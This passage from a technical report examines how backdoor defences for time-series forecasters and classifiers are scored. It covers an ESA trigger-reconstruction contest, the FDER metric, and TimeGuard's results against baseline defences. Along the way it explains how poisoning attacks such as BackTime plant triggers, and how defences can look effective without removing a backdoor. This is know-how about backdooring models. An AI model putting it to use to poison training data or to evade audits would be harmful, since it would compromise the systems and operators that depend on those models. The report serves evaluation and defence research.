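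AmbrosM assumed that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous shapes, and estimated their likely size from the organisers' example. This was sensible in a contest, but a real attacker may choose less conspicuous triggers and may not provide an example.

The organisers' first baseline similarly probed the models with preset patterns, but Kotowski and colleagues set it aside as naive, hard to scale and dependent on some knowledge of the triggers. It might well have been a stronger baseline than the adapted Neural Cleanse, since the winning solution and the most widely copied public notebook both started from a list of about 35 preset shapes.

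### What the all-zero answer reveals

The table compares the main scores. The last row averages the lowest error that any team achieved on each of the 30 triggers. It is not a contest entry, and nobody could have selected these results without knowing the answers.

| Answer | Error | Share of all-zero error removed |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.17306 | 0% |
| Adapted Neural Cleanse | 0.15039 | 13% |
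| Popular public notebook | 0.09815 | 43% |
| Second place (ESA Sports) | 0.05131 | 70% |
| Winner (AmbrosM) | 0.04428 | 74% |
| Best answer to each trigger | 0.0156 | 91% |

The adapted baseline, with an error of 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, is only slightly better than the blank answer in the first row. Without that row, a reader might conclude that the method recovers most of a typical trigger and that the winner refines this result.

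The winner, AmbrosM, had an error 71% lower than adapted Neural Cleanse's and 74% lower than the all-zero answer's, so the result looks much the same against either baseline. The missing all-zero row would matter far more for a modest improvement. A new method with an error of 0.135 would have an error 10% lower than adapted Neural Cleanse's, but still 78% as large as the all-zero answer's.

Only half of all teams beat the all-zero answer, and about 34% beat the adapted baseline. About three quarters of the teams that failed to beat the adapted baseline therefore did no better than submitting all zeros. The 34% also overstates how many teams solved the problem independently, because several had reused the public notebook and only 14 teams improved on it.

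The all-zero answer has a low error partly because much of the correct answer is zero. The 30 scored triggers have 90 channels in total, and only 45 contain any part of a trigger. The all-zero answer is exactly right in the other 45. In the affected channels, its average error is about 0.35, twice the overall figure. Kotowski and colleagues consider it a key step in getting below 0.10 to choose the right channels and set the others to zero. All the top entries whose methods they describe did this.

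The measure also penalises timing errors heavily. Suppose a trigger is one sine cycle filling the 75 steps of one channel. A blank answer has an error of 0.106, while an answer with exactly the right shape and size, but shifted by a quarter of a cycle and wrapped round at the ends, has an error of 0.150. The shifted answer is worse than a blank one once the shift exceeds a sixth of a cycle, or 12.5 steps. With five cycles in the window, that limit falls to 2.5 steps.

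One trigger in the contest was a five-cycle Morlet wavelet, a short burst of oscillation. The top three teams all found its shape but did not centre it perfectly. Kotowski and colleagues explain that the poisoned model also responds to slightly shifted versions of the wavelet, so it is hard to identify the original by searching.

A team that lost to the all-zero answer may therefore have found something useful. A shifted wave could still set off the backdoor and so warn the operator, while the all-zero answer amounts to calling all 45 models safe, which is wrong for 44 of them. The measure suits the organisers' purpose, which was to show experts the trigger's shape so they could judge whether it was hostile. That judgement is needed because harmless changes, such as a new sequence of commands, can also teach a model to respond to a pattern. The organisers would have needed a second score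 to find out how many teams could detect a backdoor at all.

The differences between the leading teams are less certain than the published analysis implies. Kotowski and colleagues report that the top five ranks differ significantly, based on 6,750 values. But the 225 values in each reconstruction come from the same search and tend to be right or wrong together, so the evidence is closer to 30 independent results than to 6,750. The gap between first and second place is 0.007, which is smaller than the penalty for getting a single channel of the control wrong.

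A trivial baseline was equally informative in another spacecraft contest. DrivenData, which ran it, reports that predicting a stationary spacecraft gave an error of 2.0. Only eight teams did better, and the best had an error of 1.90. Without the baseline, readers could not tell from the list of winners that the best team had reduced the error by only 5%.

### Limits of the contest

The test models share one architecture and come from one clean model, trained on three channels of one mission, whereas an operator's models may vary in these respects. Most of the triggers are simple shapes, but the organisers included a random, rapidly switching one that nobody could have guessed. AmbrosM and the third-placed team, Shotte, reconstructed it accurately, so the best methods don't depend entirely on a list of familiar shapes.

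Knowing the trigger's size made the search much easier. An auditor who didn't know it would have to repeat the search for many possible lengths, and the winning method already takes 13 hours for 45 models, or about 17 minutes each. ESA Sports, the runner-up, came close to the winning score in about an hour. The contest had no limit on computing time, so speed did not affect the ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the contest supplies clean data and a clean model of the same architecture, which a real defender may not have. The objection about data is stronger, because AmbrosM and ESA Sports both tested candidate triggers on clean telemetry, but their losses needed only the poisoned model. They compared that model's forecasts with and without a candidate trigger.

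The organisers expected some of the top teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the seven whose methods they describe did. It is unclear whether anyone tried this and failed. In TrojAI, comparing weights was much easier when models came from a common source, so it is still an obvious baseline to try on these 45 models.

The most serious limit is that the backdoor makes the model repeat the trigger in its forecast. Both losses described above favour a forecast that copies the candidate trigger, and AmbrosM's replacement step depends entirely on this copying. In BackTime, the forecasting attack discussed earlier, the trigger and the target pattern have different shapes, and the trigger varies from one input to the next. The true trigger would score badly on AmbrosM's loss, and there would be no single trigger to reconstruct, so the winning score of 0.044 is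 not evidence that the method would find a BackTime backdoor.

One control is also too few to measure false alarms. Of the 217 teams, 170 got the control right in at least one submission, but that count includes any team that submitted a blank answer. ESA Sports set its answer to zero by hand because its search failed to converge. An operator who checks mainly clean models needs to know how often a method reports a trigger that isn't there, and measuring this would take dozens of clean models.

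Kotowski and colleagues recommend that future contests include BackTime or BadTime attacks, several triggers per model, varying delays, and either many more models or a limit on computing time. The third contest in the same ESA series used images instead of telemetry. EASi, a workshop on explainable AI in space, describes the contest's task as the "de-poisoning of object detection models". The images are telescope pictures of space debris, according to ESA's *AI COMPETITION*, a notice for the April 2026 launch.

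### Other trivial references for time series

Submitting all zeros is a suitable baseline only when the task is to reconstruct a trigger. Defences that flag inputs, repair models or filter data need other trivial baselines.

For detectors, one reference is random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues include it in their table for the three adapted detectors, with an AUROC of 0.500 and an F1 score of 0.500. The F1 score suggests that about half of the test windows contained a trigger. If so, a detector that flags every window would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives:

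F1 = 2 · 0.5 · 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

TeCo, the best of the adapted detectors, had an average F1 of 0.559, and no detector exceeded 0.591 on any dataset. Flagging every window would give a higher F1 than any of them, although it is useless in practice. AUROC would reveal this, because a detector that gives every window the same score gets 0.5.

Three further baselines would be easy to run for defences that filter data or repair a forecaster. They are proposals, since none of the studies discussed here reports them.

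Fine-tuning and similar repairs need a trusted clean subset of the data. A defender who has one could instead discard the suspect model and the rest of the data, then train a new model from scratch on that subset alone. The new model could not learn the backdoor because its training data would contain no poisoned examples.

The new model's forecasts would probably be worse, but it matters how much worse. On the PEMS03 traffic data, fine-tuning left a clean error of about 19.0. If a model trained only on the 785 clean windows used for fine-tuning matched that, there would be no reason to repair the old one, whereas a clean error of 30 would mean the repair was preserving something valuable.

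The new model needs enough training for the comparison to be fair. With 64 windows per update, one pass through 785 windows gives 13 updates, compared with about 246 for the full training set, so the same number of passes would leave the new model badly undertrained. The tester should train it until the error on held-out clean windows stops falling, and could also try a smaller model, which may suit the small dataset better.

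**Smoothing the inputs.** A defender could replace each reading with the average of itself and the two before it, and leave the model unchanged. Suppose a four-step trigger adds 10, −10, 10 and −10 to an otherwise steady signal. Smoothing reduces the largest disturbance to 3.3. If the trigger instead adds 10 at all four steps, the smoothed disturbance at those steps is 3.3, 6.7, 10 and 10, which leaves much of the trigger in place.

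Trojan Horse Hunt provides some indirect evidence for this difference. ESA Sports smoothed its reconstructed triggers and did poorly on the rapidly switching one, mainly because of the smoothing. A filter applied to live inputs would similarly blur such a trigger but hardly affect a constant shift. A complex defence that stops only rapid triggers should therefore beat smoothing before its authors credit the result to a more sophisticated mechanism.

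Smoothing also removes real information, especially from the most recent readings, which often matter most for a short forecast. A tester should report the clean error with smoothing and try several window lengths. A fair test would also include a model trained on smoothed data, since a model trained on raw readings may do badly only because smoothed inputs differ from its training data.

**Repeating the last value.** The simplest forecaster predicts that every channel will stay at its latest reading. It has no weights to train, so it cannot have learned a backdoor. Its error on clean data limits how much accuracy a network can reasonably lose to a defence. If a defended neural network forecasts worse than this, the owner would be better off without the network.

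An attacker who can alter the live readings can still influence this forecaster, because changing the last reading shifts the whole forecast. This is ordinary input tampering, which no backdoor defence would prevent. The target error would also need careful interpretation. In the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target is a fixed pattern added to the reading just before the trigger. If the trigger ends at a value close to that reading, the last-value forecast misses the target by roughly the average size of the pattern, which is the target error of a forecaster that ignores the pattern altogether.

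For signals with a strong cycle, such as the spacecraft channels, a better simple forecaster repeats the most recent cycle. But it would also copy any trigger in that cycle into the forecast. If it repeated the whole 400-step input, it would satisfy the contest's second equation, f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T, for every possible trigger. A model that repeats a pattern is therefore not necessarily backdoored. The organisers ruled out this explanation for their own models by checking that the clean model did not respond to the triggers, but an auditor without a clean model could not do the same.

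## Scores that make a damaged model look defended

A defence can raise a forecaster's target error without removing the backdoor, just by making the model forecast badly. A bad forecast is usually far from both the attacker's pattern and the truth. Nguyen and colleagues call this a false win.

Their results for TimesNet on the Weather data, under the BackTime attack, contain an example. The defence is TED, which filters the training data.

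| Model | Clean error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 14.9 | 24.4 |
| After TED | 26.3 | 47.6 |

The target error almost doubled, but the clean error also rose by 76%, so the target error alone can make a damaged model look like a successful defence. Averaging over models makes this harder to spot. TED raised the average target error across all three forecasting models from 15.9 to 24.4, and TimesNet alone accounts for 91% of that rise.

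A false win can also mislead researchers about which parts of a defence matter. TimeGuard, Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, trains on the windows in each channel that it classes as reliable, and by the end of training it uses half of them. It selects windows with a low loss from those that do not closely resemble other windows, because poisoned windows tend to look alike. In one experiment, the researchers dropped the resemblance rule later in training and selected windows by loss alone. Under the Random attack on the PEMS03 traffic data, SimpleTM's target error then rose from 173.7 to 194.0, but its clean error also rose, from 17.5 to 20.0. Judged by target error alone, TimeGuard works better without the rule.

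### Two scores that include the damage

The defence effectiveness rate (DER), introduced earlier with BackdoorBench, sets the fall in a classifier's ASR against the fall in its clean accuracy. Forecasting errors are in the units of the data, so Nguyen and colleagues kept the form of the score but replaced the two falls with relative changes. They call the result the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER):

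r_P = 1 − (undefended MAE_P / defended MAE_P)

r_C = 1 − (undefended MAE_C / defended MAE_C)

FDER = (max(0, r_P) − max(0, r_C) + 1) / 2

Under BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard changed the average clean error from 17.607 to 18.048 and the average target error from 14.201 to 39.303. This gives:

r_P = 1 − 14.201/39.303 = 0.639

r_C = 1 − 17.607/18.048 = 0.024

FDER = (0.639 − 0.024 + 1) / 2 = 0.807

Nguyen and colleagues calculate FDER for each forecasting model (0.847, 0.875 and 0.701) and publish the average, 0.808. This is not quite the same as calculating FDER from average errors.

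The difference is much larger for PDB under the Random attack, where the average errors give an FDER of 0.81 but the published value is 0.693. PDB raised SimpleTM's target error to 118, which dominates the average error, while PDB's FDER on TimesNet was only 0.470. Anyone checking a published FDER therefore needs the errors for each model.

### What a score of 0.5 means

A defence has an FDER of 0.5 if it changes nothing, but also if it multiplies the clean and target errors by the same factor, because r_P and r_C are then equal and cancel out. TED came close to this on TimesNet, where it multiplied the clean error by 1.76 and the target error by 1.95, and its FDER was 0.528.

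If the clean error does not rise and the target error grows by a factor of k, the formula simplifies to FDER = 1 − 1/(2k).

| Growth in target error | FDER |
|---|---|
| 1.02 times | 0.51 |
| 1.25 times | 0.60 |
| 2 times | 0.75 |
| 5 times | 0.90 |
| 10 times | 0.95 |

A score of 0.51 may therefore mean a 2% rise in target error, which is almost no effect. A reader who assumes the scale starts at zero could easily think the defence half works.

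A defence can also score 0.5 when it makes the attack stronger, because the formula counts any fall in target error as zero. When Nguyen and colleagues applied ESTI to FEDformer on Weather, the target error under BackTime fell from 8.0 to 4.9, so triggered forecasts came closer to the attacker's pattern. The clean error also fell, and the FDER was exactly 0.500.

Scores near 0.5 are sensitive to the figures for the undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues report two different sets of errors for the undefended model under BackTime on PEMS03, and the second set nearly matches the results for IMS. The table shows FDER for TimesNet recalculated with the second set.

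| Defence | Published FDER | FDER with the other undefended errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.440 | 0.526 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.460 | 0.547 |
| NAD | 0.453 | 0.542 |
| IMS | 0.441 | 0.500 |

The published scores suggest that all four defences did more harm than good on TimesNet. When the scores are recalculated with the other undefended errors, three of the defences helped slightly and IMS had no effect. It isn't certain which undefended model those three started from, so their TimesNet scores can't show whether they helped.

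### Damage that still scores well

FDER is 0.5 when both errors grow by the same factor. If damage instead adds a similar amount to both errors, the smaller error grows by a larger factor. After a successful attack, the smaller error is often the target error.

SOFTS, another forecasting model in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, had a clean error of 16.3 and a target error of 2.9 under the Random attack. A defence that only added 10 to both errors would raise the clean error by 61%, yet its FDER would be 0.70, slightly above PDB's published average of 0.693 for the same attack on the three main models. The more precisely the backdoored model follows the attacker's pattern, the more easily general damage can produce a high FDER.

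FDER also measures how much a defence raises clean error relative to the poisoned model, which the attack itself may have harmed. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned every channel of PEMS03 with BackTime, TimesNet's clean error was 27.5 without a defence, compared with 20.3 when trained on clean data. PDB lowered the error to 23.7, which is still 17% worse than training on clean data, but the formula deducts nothing because 23.7 is below 27.5.

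DER has similar weaknesses. Take the activity recogniser from the start, with a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 97%, and suppose it labels 188 of the 200 sitting segments correctly. A defence now stops it from ever answering "sitting" and changes nothing else on clean inputs. ASR falls to zero and clean accuracy to 75.2%, so:

DER = (0.97 − 0.188 + 1) / 2 = 0.89

The device no longer detects when its wearer is sitting, but the score looks excellent. Reporting accuracy separately for the attacker's target class would reveal this failure.

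With only two classes, even a model that always gives the same answer can get a high DER. If the classes are equally common and the same ASR and accuracy apply before the defence, a model that always gives the non-target label has a DER of (0.97 − 0.44 + 1)/2 = 0.77. Many time-series datasets have two classes, and two of the defended models that Dong and colleagues tested on Coffee appear to have behaved this way.

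Publishing the two underlying numbers for every model next to the combined score fixes the problem with both scores. An owner can then set a limit on acceptable damage, such as a 5% rise in clean error, and compare only the defences that stay within it.

### How high the target error should go

Nguyen and colleagues treat a higher target error as always better. But the reference model trained on clean data also has a target error, and raising the error above that level does not remove any more of the backdoor.

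Their paper reports clean error for clean-trained models but not target error. The nearest substitute comes from Lin and colleagues, whose clean-trained FEDformer had a target error of 39.86 on PEMS03. For FEDformer under BackTime, the last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the undefended model's target error and this value each defence closed. These shares were calculated for this report and are approximate, because the reference value comes from another paper and was measured on inputs without a trigger.

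| Model | Target error | FDER | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10.8 | 0.500 | 0% |
| PDB | 14.5 | 0.601 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 0.687 | 24% |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.4 | 0.740 | 37% |
| TimeGuard | 41.2 | 0.847 | 105% |

TimeGuard's result is about what one would expect if the backdoor were gone. Fine-Pruning's FDER is not much lower, but Fine-Pruning closed little more than a third of the gap.

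Under the Random attack, however, TimeGuard's target error on FEDformer was 100.4, about two and a half times the reference. A rough calculation shows that these forecasts cannot be accurate. The clean-trained FEDformer's forecasts were on average 39.86 from the attacker's pattern and 15.78 from the true future, so the pattern and the true future are at most about 55.6 apart. A forecast 100.4 from the pattern must then be at least 44.8 from the true future, compared with TimeGuard's clean error of 16.6 on this model.

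The trigger is a more likely cause of this than damage from TimeGuard, since the model's clean error hardly rose. The trigger overwrites the last four readings in the affected channels, and a model without any backdoor also relies on those readings. The results for eight forecasting models fit this explanation. With TimeGuard, their target errors were all between 32 and 41 under BackTime, but ranged from 40 to 221 under Random. If the trigger also distorts the forecasts of clean-trained models, much of the high target error under Random comes from ordinary input tampering and is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

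Running the clean-trained model on the same triggered inputs would settle the question. Lin and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment on which time steps are easiest to attack. They point out that if the target pattern resembles the true future, the target error is low even when the attack has failed. For instance, a steadily rising pattern would often be close to the true values during the morning rush hour. They therefore subtracted the clean-trained model's error on the poisoned data from the attacked model's. In their main results, however, they ran the clean-trained models on inputs without triggers. *BadTime* does the same.

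A tester could also measure how far the forecast on triggered input is from the true future. This is the forecasting counterpart of robust accuracy, and testers can compute it whenever they insert triggers into real recordings. Nguyen and colleagues show plots in which TimeGuard partly recovers the true trend, but they give no average. *BadTime* reports this distance only for the variables that the attacker is not trying to control.

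"Target error" can also mean different things. *BadTime* compares the forecast for a triggered input with the attacker's pattern in the first part and with the true future in the rest. A model that forecasts the later steps badly therefore has a higher target error even if it reproduces the attacker's pattern exactly. This makes it even easier for a defence that has only damaged the model to look successful.

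### Triggers that work without a backdoor

The same check matters for classifiers. ASR measures only how often a trigger produces the attacker's label, which can happen without any backdoor. For example, a flat stretch of signal may look like sitting, or the attacker may have optimised the trigger until it also fools ordinary classifiers.

Suppose a clean-trained activity recogniser labels 480 of the 800 triggered segments "sitting", an ASR of 60%. If the backdoored model's ASR is 97%, the backdoor accounts for at most 37 points. A defence that reduces ASR to 60% has achieved as much as removing the backdoor can, but it would look like a failure in a results table. If another defence reduces ASR to 5%, it has either made the model more robust to this kind of disturbance in general or made it less likely to predict "sitting" for any input. Accuracy on real sitting segments would help distinguish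 the two.

Such effects are not just hypothetical, as the jailbreaking results for Mistral-7B showed earlier.

Few of the time-series studies discussed here report the check. Kotowski and colleagues confirmed that the clean spacecraft model did not respond to their triggers. Jiang and colleagues give clean accuracy for their clean-trained classifiers but no ASR, so their tables do not show how low a perfect defence would bring the ASR. Omitting the check matters most for attacks such as TimeTrojan and FreqBack, whose triggers are designed around what a model responds to.

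Comparing an attacked model with a clean-trained one can also reveal that the attack has barely worked. *BadTime* compares BackTime with clean-trained models on seven datasets and six forecasting models, using 96-step forecasts. BackTime's average target error was 0.673, only 7% below the clean-trained models' 0.725, and in 14 of the 42 combinations it was higher. A defence tested on those 14 would have little or no backdoor to remove. These results do not show that BackTime is weak in general, because they come from a paper promoting a rival attack and the clean-trained models again received inputs without triggers. Even so, a tester should confirm that the attack works on every model before scoring a defence against it.

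### Running a defence where there is no attack

If most datasets are clean, the drop in accuracy that a defence causes on clean data is the drop most owners will see. Tests on backdoored models cannot measure it properly, because part of the change in accuracy in those tests may come from removing the poison.

Nguyen and colleagues ran four defences that act during training on unpoisoned PEMS03 data. The table shows the change in clean error relative to ordinary training.

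| Defence | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | +8.0% | +2.0% | +3.7% |
| PDB | +7.4% | +6.2% | +10.1% |
| ESTI | +1.5% | +3.6% | −0.7% |
| TimeGuard | +6.5% | +2.4% | −2.2% |

According to the paper's text, ESTI and TimeGuard lose no more than about 3.5% on any of the three models, but its own figures show a 6.5% loss for TimeGuard on FEDformer. TimeGuard's average error rises by only 1.8%, partly because the error on TimesNet fell. Some loss is unsurprising, since TimeGuard leaves out half of the windows in each channel even when all are clean.

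Small differences in this table may be due to chance. TimesNet's clean error was 20.3 after ordinary training on clean data and 19.5 after training on data poisoned with BackTime. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a forecaster, so this difference of about 4% could well come from variation between training runs. Repeated runs would show whether the 2.2% improvement with TimeGuard is real.

The experiment does not cover methods that filter data before training or repair the model afterwards. It also leaves out triggered inputs. With them, a tester could check directly for false wins by applying the defence to a clean-trained model and measuring the target error before and after. That model has no backdoor, so any rise must have another cause. If the target error rises from 40 to 60 there, a rise to 60 on the backdoored model is not evidence that the defence removed the backdoor completely, because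 20 points of the rise could come from the same side effect.

For a defence that flags inputs while the model is in use, the equivalent harm is false alarms. *BadTime* sets its anomaly detectors to flag 5% of clean inputs. PEMS03 has one time step every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a detector run at every step with that setting would raise about 14 false alarms a day on a road network that is not under attack.

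## How the choice of baseline changes the size of a result

Papers often sum up a new defence in a single ratio, such as "twice the target error of the leading baseline". The choice of baseline can change that ratio as much as the quality of the defence can. TimeGuard is a useful example because Nguyen and colleagues publish its results for each model, dataset and attack next to those of ten adapted defences.

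### How TimeGuard works

TimeGuard avoids the dilution described earlier by deciding separately for each channel of each window whether to train on it. On PEMS03, with 358 channels and about 15,700 training windows, that makes about 5.6 million decisions. Each channel has its own pool of trusted windows, and the training loss counts only those:

L = Σ m(t,c) · ℓ(t,c) / Σ m(t,c)

Here ℓ(t,c) is the forecasting error on channel c in the window at time t, and m(t,c) is 1 if the window is in that channel's pool and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the past values of every channel, including any trigger. But as long as the poisoned entries stay out of the pool, the loss never trains the model to forecast the attacker's pattern.

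TimeGuard uses two tests to fill the pools at the start. The backward test trains a second model of the same design for 10 rounds to reconstruct the past from the future. In each channel, the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error pass. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the attacker creates a link from the trigger to the target pattern but not from the pattern back to the trigger, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. Their reasoning is weaker for an attack with one fixed trigger, because the same trigger then always precedes the same pattern, and the backward link should be about as easy to learn as the forward one.

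The neighbour test looks for windows that closely resemble others. Poisoned windows share a target pattern and often have similar triggers, so they tend to form tight clusters. For each window, TimeGuard finds the K most similar windows in the same channel (K is 20 or 32) and averages their distances:

S(i) = (1/K) · Σ (1 − r(i,j))

The correlation r(i,j) compares the shapes of windows i and j and ignores their level and scale. Steps near the boundary between past and future count most. A step two places from the boundary has 61% of the full weight, one four places away has 14%, and one six places away has 1%, so the comparison depends mainly on the end of the trigger and the beginning of the target pattern. The 20% of windows with the largest average distance pass.

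A window has to pass both tests to enter the first pool. If the tests were unrelated, only about 4% of windows would pass both (0.2 × 0.2). The forecaster trains on this small pool for 10 rounds. Over the next 90, TimeGuard rebuilds the pool every round, growing it from 20% to 50% of the windows in each channel. It shortlists the windows that least resemble those outside the pool, then admits the ones with the lowest forecasting error. With the looser of its two settings, the final shortlist covers 75% of the windows and still excludes the quarter that most resemble windows outside the pool.

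Some of the excluded windows will be ordinary patterns that recur often. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if the trigger and target look like a common clean pattern, TimeGuard must either discard real data or keep some of the poison.

They support the neighbour test with a theorem about a simpler forecaster, which averages the futures of earlier windows and gives more weight to those that resemble the current input. For a triggered input, the distance between its forecast and the attacker's target is at most:

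(N_b · M · ε) / (N_p · e^(−bσ²)) + L · σ

N_p is the number of poisoned windows, N_b is the number of unpoisoned windows, and σ measures how far the poisoned inputs lie from the triggered input. ε is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any unpoisoned window, and M bounds how far the futures of the unpoisoned windows lie from the target. The constant b sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and L bounds how quickly the target changes with the input.

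When the poisoned inputs cluster tightly, σ is small, which lowers this upper limit. The theorem therefore shows that clustering helps an attack succeed, but not that an attack needs it, because the forecast may still come close to the target when the limit is large.

### The same result against different baselines

Under the Random attack, which uses one fixed trigger, TimeGuard's average target error on PEMS03 is 104.677. The table shows how many times higher this error is than the best result in each set of baselines.

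| Baselines included | Strongest of them | Its target error | TimeGuard's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | Undefended model | 17.8 | 5.9 |
| Only defences that need no trusted clean data | ABL | 19.1 | 5.5 |
| All except PDB | Fine-Pruning | 31.6 | 3.3 |
| All ten | PDB | 54.7 | 1.9 |

Leaving out PDB would raise the headline ratio from 1.9 to 3.3. Nguyen and colleagues deserve credit for including it, since a researcher could have justified omitting it on the grounds that the adapted PDB requires the trigger's length. The ratio would stay at 1.9 if all nine other baselines were left out. A long list of baselines therefore does not prevent an inflated ratio if the strongest one is missing.

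The strongest baseline differs between models, so the multiples do too. On FEDformer, TimeGuard's target error is 3.9 times PDB's but only 2.0 times Fine-Pruning's. On SimpleTM, where PDB was the strongest baseline, TimeGuard's target error is 1.5 times PDB's. If each model is paired with its own strongest baseline, the baselines' average target error is 62.4 and TimeGuard's multiple falls to 1.7. An owner would not have the hindsight to choose baselines this way, but the pairing shows how much the result can depend on using a single "leading baseline" for every model.

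### Where the lead shrinks

The abstract of the TimeGuard paper reports an improvement of 1.96 times over the leading baseline. This figure is the average improvement over PDB across three attacks, all on PEMS03. The next table shows the improvement over PDB for all three datasets and all four attacks.

| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 1.91 | 1.61 | 2.22 | 1.75 |
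| Weather | 1.95 | 1.18 | 3.24 | 1.18 |
| ETTm1 | 2.18 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 1.01 |

The 12 multiples average 1.8, only slightly below the headline figure, but they vary widely. The highest, 3.24, partly reflects a poor result for PDB, which raised the clean error by 42% in that test. ESTI had a higher target error than PDB in the same test, and TimeGuard's multiple over ESTI is 2.3.

TimeGuard's lead over PDB almost disappears under the BackTime attack on ETTm1, the electricity transformer data. Its target error is 1.443 and PDB's is 1.422, a difference of 1.5%. Its clean error is 1.268, 14% above the undefended model's 1.114, and PDB's is 1.274. Across attacks, TimeGuard raised clean error by 8% to 18% on ETTm1 and by at most 2.5% on PEMS03. Only the PEMS03 result supports the statement in Nguyen and colleagues' plain-language summary that TimeGuard leaves normal forecasting performance nearly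 unchanged.

Averages over models hide some outright defeats. The three datasets, three models and four attacks make 36 combinations, and TimeGuard has the highest FDER, the score that combines clean and target error, in 32 of them. The other four all involve FEDformer:

| Dataset and attack | Best defence | Its clean and target error | TimeGuard's clean and target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, Manhattan | ESTI | 8.57 / 102.2 | 9.58 / 96.0 |
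| Weather, BackTime | Fine-tuning | 9.52 / 69.5 | 10.09 / 43.2 |
| ETTm1, FreqBack-TSF | Fine-tuning | 1.22 / 1.76 | 1.30 / 1.91 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | NAD | 1.16 / 1.67 | 1.26 / 1.30 |

On Weather under BackTime, plain fine-tuning had a target error 61% higher than TimeGuard's and a lower clean error. Someone who tested only this dataset, attack and model would have concluded that fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, was the better defence. All the baselines that beat TimeGuard in this table need trusted clean data, which TimeGuard does not require, but fine-tuning is worth trying first when such data is available.

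Most of the paper's follow-up tests compare TimeGuard only with PDB, and some include no other defence. The paper reports that on AutoTimes, a forecaster built on a language model, TimeGuard raises target error to at least 5.14 times that of the undefended model. It gives no PDB result for the two smaller versions of AutoTimes. For the largest version, built on LLaMA-7B, TimeGuard's target error is 5.5 times that of the undefended model but only 1.3 times that of PDB.

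The table shows how far apart these two multiples are in the other follow-up tests. Its last column compares TimeGuard's clean error with PDB's.

| Test | Multiple of undefended model | Multiple of PDB | Clean error relative to PDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, BackTime in every channel | 2.0 | 1.2 | −3% |
| PEMS03, BadTime attack | 1.8 | 1.0 | −11% |
| GBA (traffic, 2,352 channels), BackTime | 1.9 | 1.5 | +9% |
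| Exchange rates, BackTime | 2.4 | 1.0 | −31% |
| Bike rentals, Random | 4.0 | 2.1 | +9% |

For BadTime and the exchange-rate data, TimeGuard and PDB have nearly the same target error, and TimeGuard's advantage is its lower clean error. A single ratio based on target error can therefore also understate a defence's benefit. On the GBA data, TimeGuard did worse than PDB on one of the three models, SimpleTM, where its clean error was 39.9 compared with PDB's 32.4, and its FDER was 0.566 compared with 0.612.

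### The defence's own simpler versions

Another useful baseline comes from an ablation study, which tests the new method with some of its parts removed. Researchers usually present it separately from the comparison with rival methods. The table gives the averages for TimeGuard on PEMS03, with clean error listed first and target error second.

| Version | Random attack | BackTime attack |
|---|---|---|
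| Full TimeGuard | 17.9 / 104.7 | 18.0 / 39.3 |
| No backward test | 18.1 / 104.4 | 18.6 / 39.6 |
| No neighbour test at the start | 18.6 / 104.5 | 18.4 / 38.3 |
| Neither test at the start | 18.3 / 91.8 | 18.3 / 38.6 |
| Pool grows by low error alone | 19.7 / 76.4 | 20.1 / 22.9 |
| Whole windows instead of channels | 18.3 / 16.1 | 19.1 / 14.9 |

With both starting tests removed, TimeGuard keeps 88% of its target error under Random and 98% under BackTime. These figures do not support Nguyen and colleagues' description of the tests as critical. The full method's target error is 1.14 times that of this simpler version under Random and 1.02 times under BackTime, far below its multiples over PDB. Choosing by channel and using neighbour distance as the pool grows account for nearly all of the benefit. Removing only the backward test makes little difference under Random, as one would expect if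 a fixed trigger is easy to reconstruct.

The version that grows the pool by low error alone has a misleading average, in addition to the misleadingly good SimpleTM result discussed earlier under false wins. Its average target error under Random is 76.4, which is 1.4 times that of PDB, the leading baseline, but nearly all of the gain comes from SimpleTM. Its target errors on FEDformer and TimesNet are 15.8 and 19.5, almost the same as with no defence, so it protects only one of the three models.

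In the ablation under the Manhattan attack, the averages for three versions are unreliable, probably because of a copying error. For the version without the neighbour test, the version without the backward test and the version that selects whole windows, the clean and target errors listed for SimpleTM are identical to FEDformer's to three decimal places. The averages seem to give the starting tests a bigger role, as the target error falls from 97.4 to 72.0 without the neighbour test and to 73.2 without the backward test. However, it is 87.2 without either, which makes little sense if each test matters so much.

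### Unequal conditions

The ratio between two defences' results also depends on what each defence is given. The table summarises the conditions in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, and its last column gives the number of combinations of settings they list for each method.

| Defence | Trusted clean data | What else it needs | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGuard | No | Control of training | 4 |
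| PDB | Yes | Control of training, the trigger's length, and a change to every live input | 9 |
| ABL | No | Control of training | 1 |
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | The finished model | 6 |
| NAD | Yes | The finished model | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | The finished model | 1 |

PDB is given clean data and the trigger's length, and TimeGuard is given neither, so TimeGuard's lead over PDB is more impressive than the ratio suggests. Fine-Pruning also receives clean data, but TimeGuard has the advantage of being able to retrain the model from scratch, which is impossible for someone who bought a finished model and never saw the training data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes ABL and PDB, which both act during training, as defences that assume a stronger defender, and TimeGuard assumes one too.

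Image researchers have ways to account for differences in what defences require. According to Wu and colleagues, BackdoorBench gives repair methods a backdoored model and a small clean subset as standard. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compares its new defence separately with the two methods that have the same requirements. If TimeGuard's results were grouped this way, its multiple under Random would be 5.5 among defences that need no clean data. The fairer comparison gives the larger multiple here because the rivals with equal resources are so weak.

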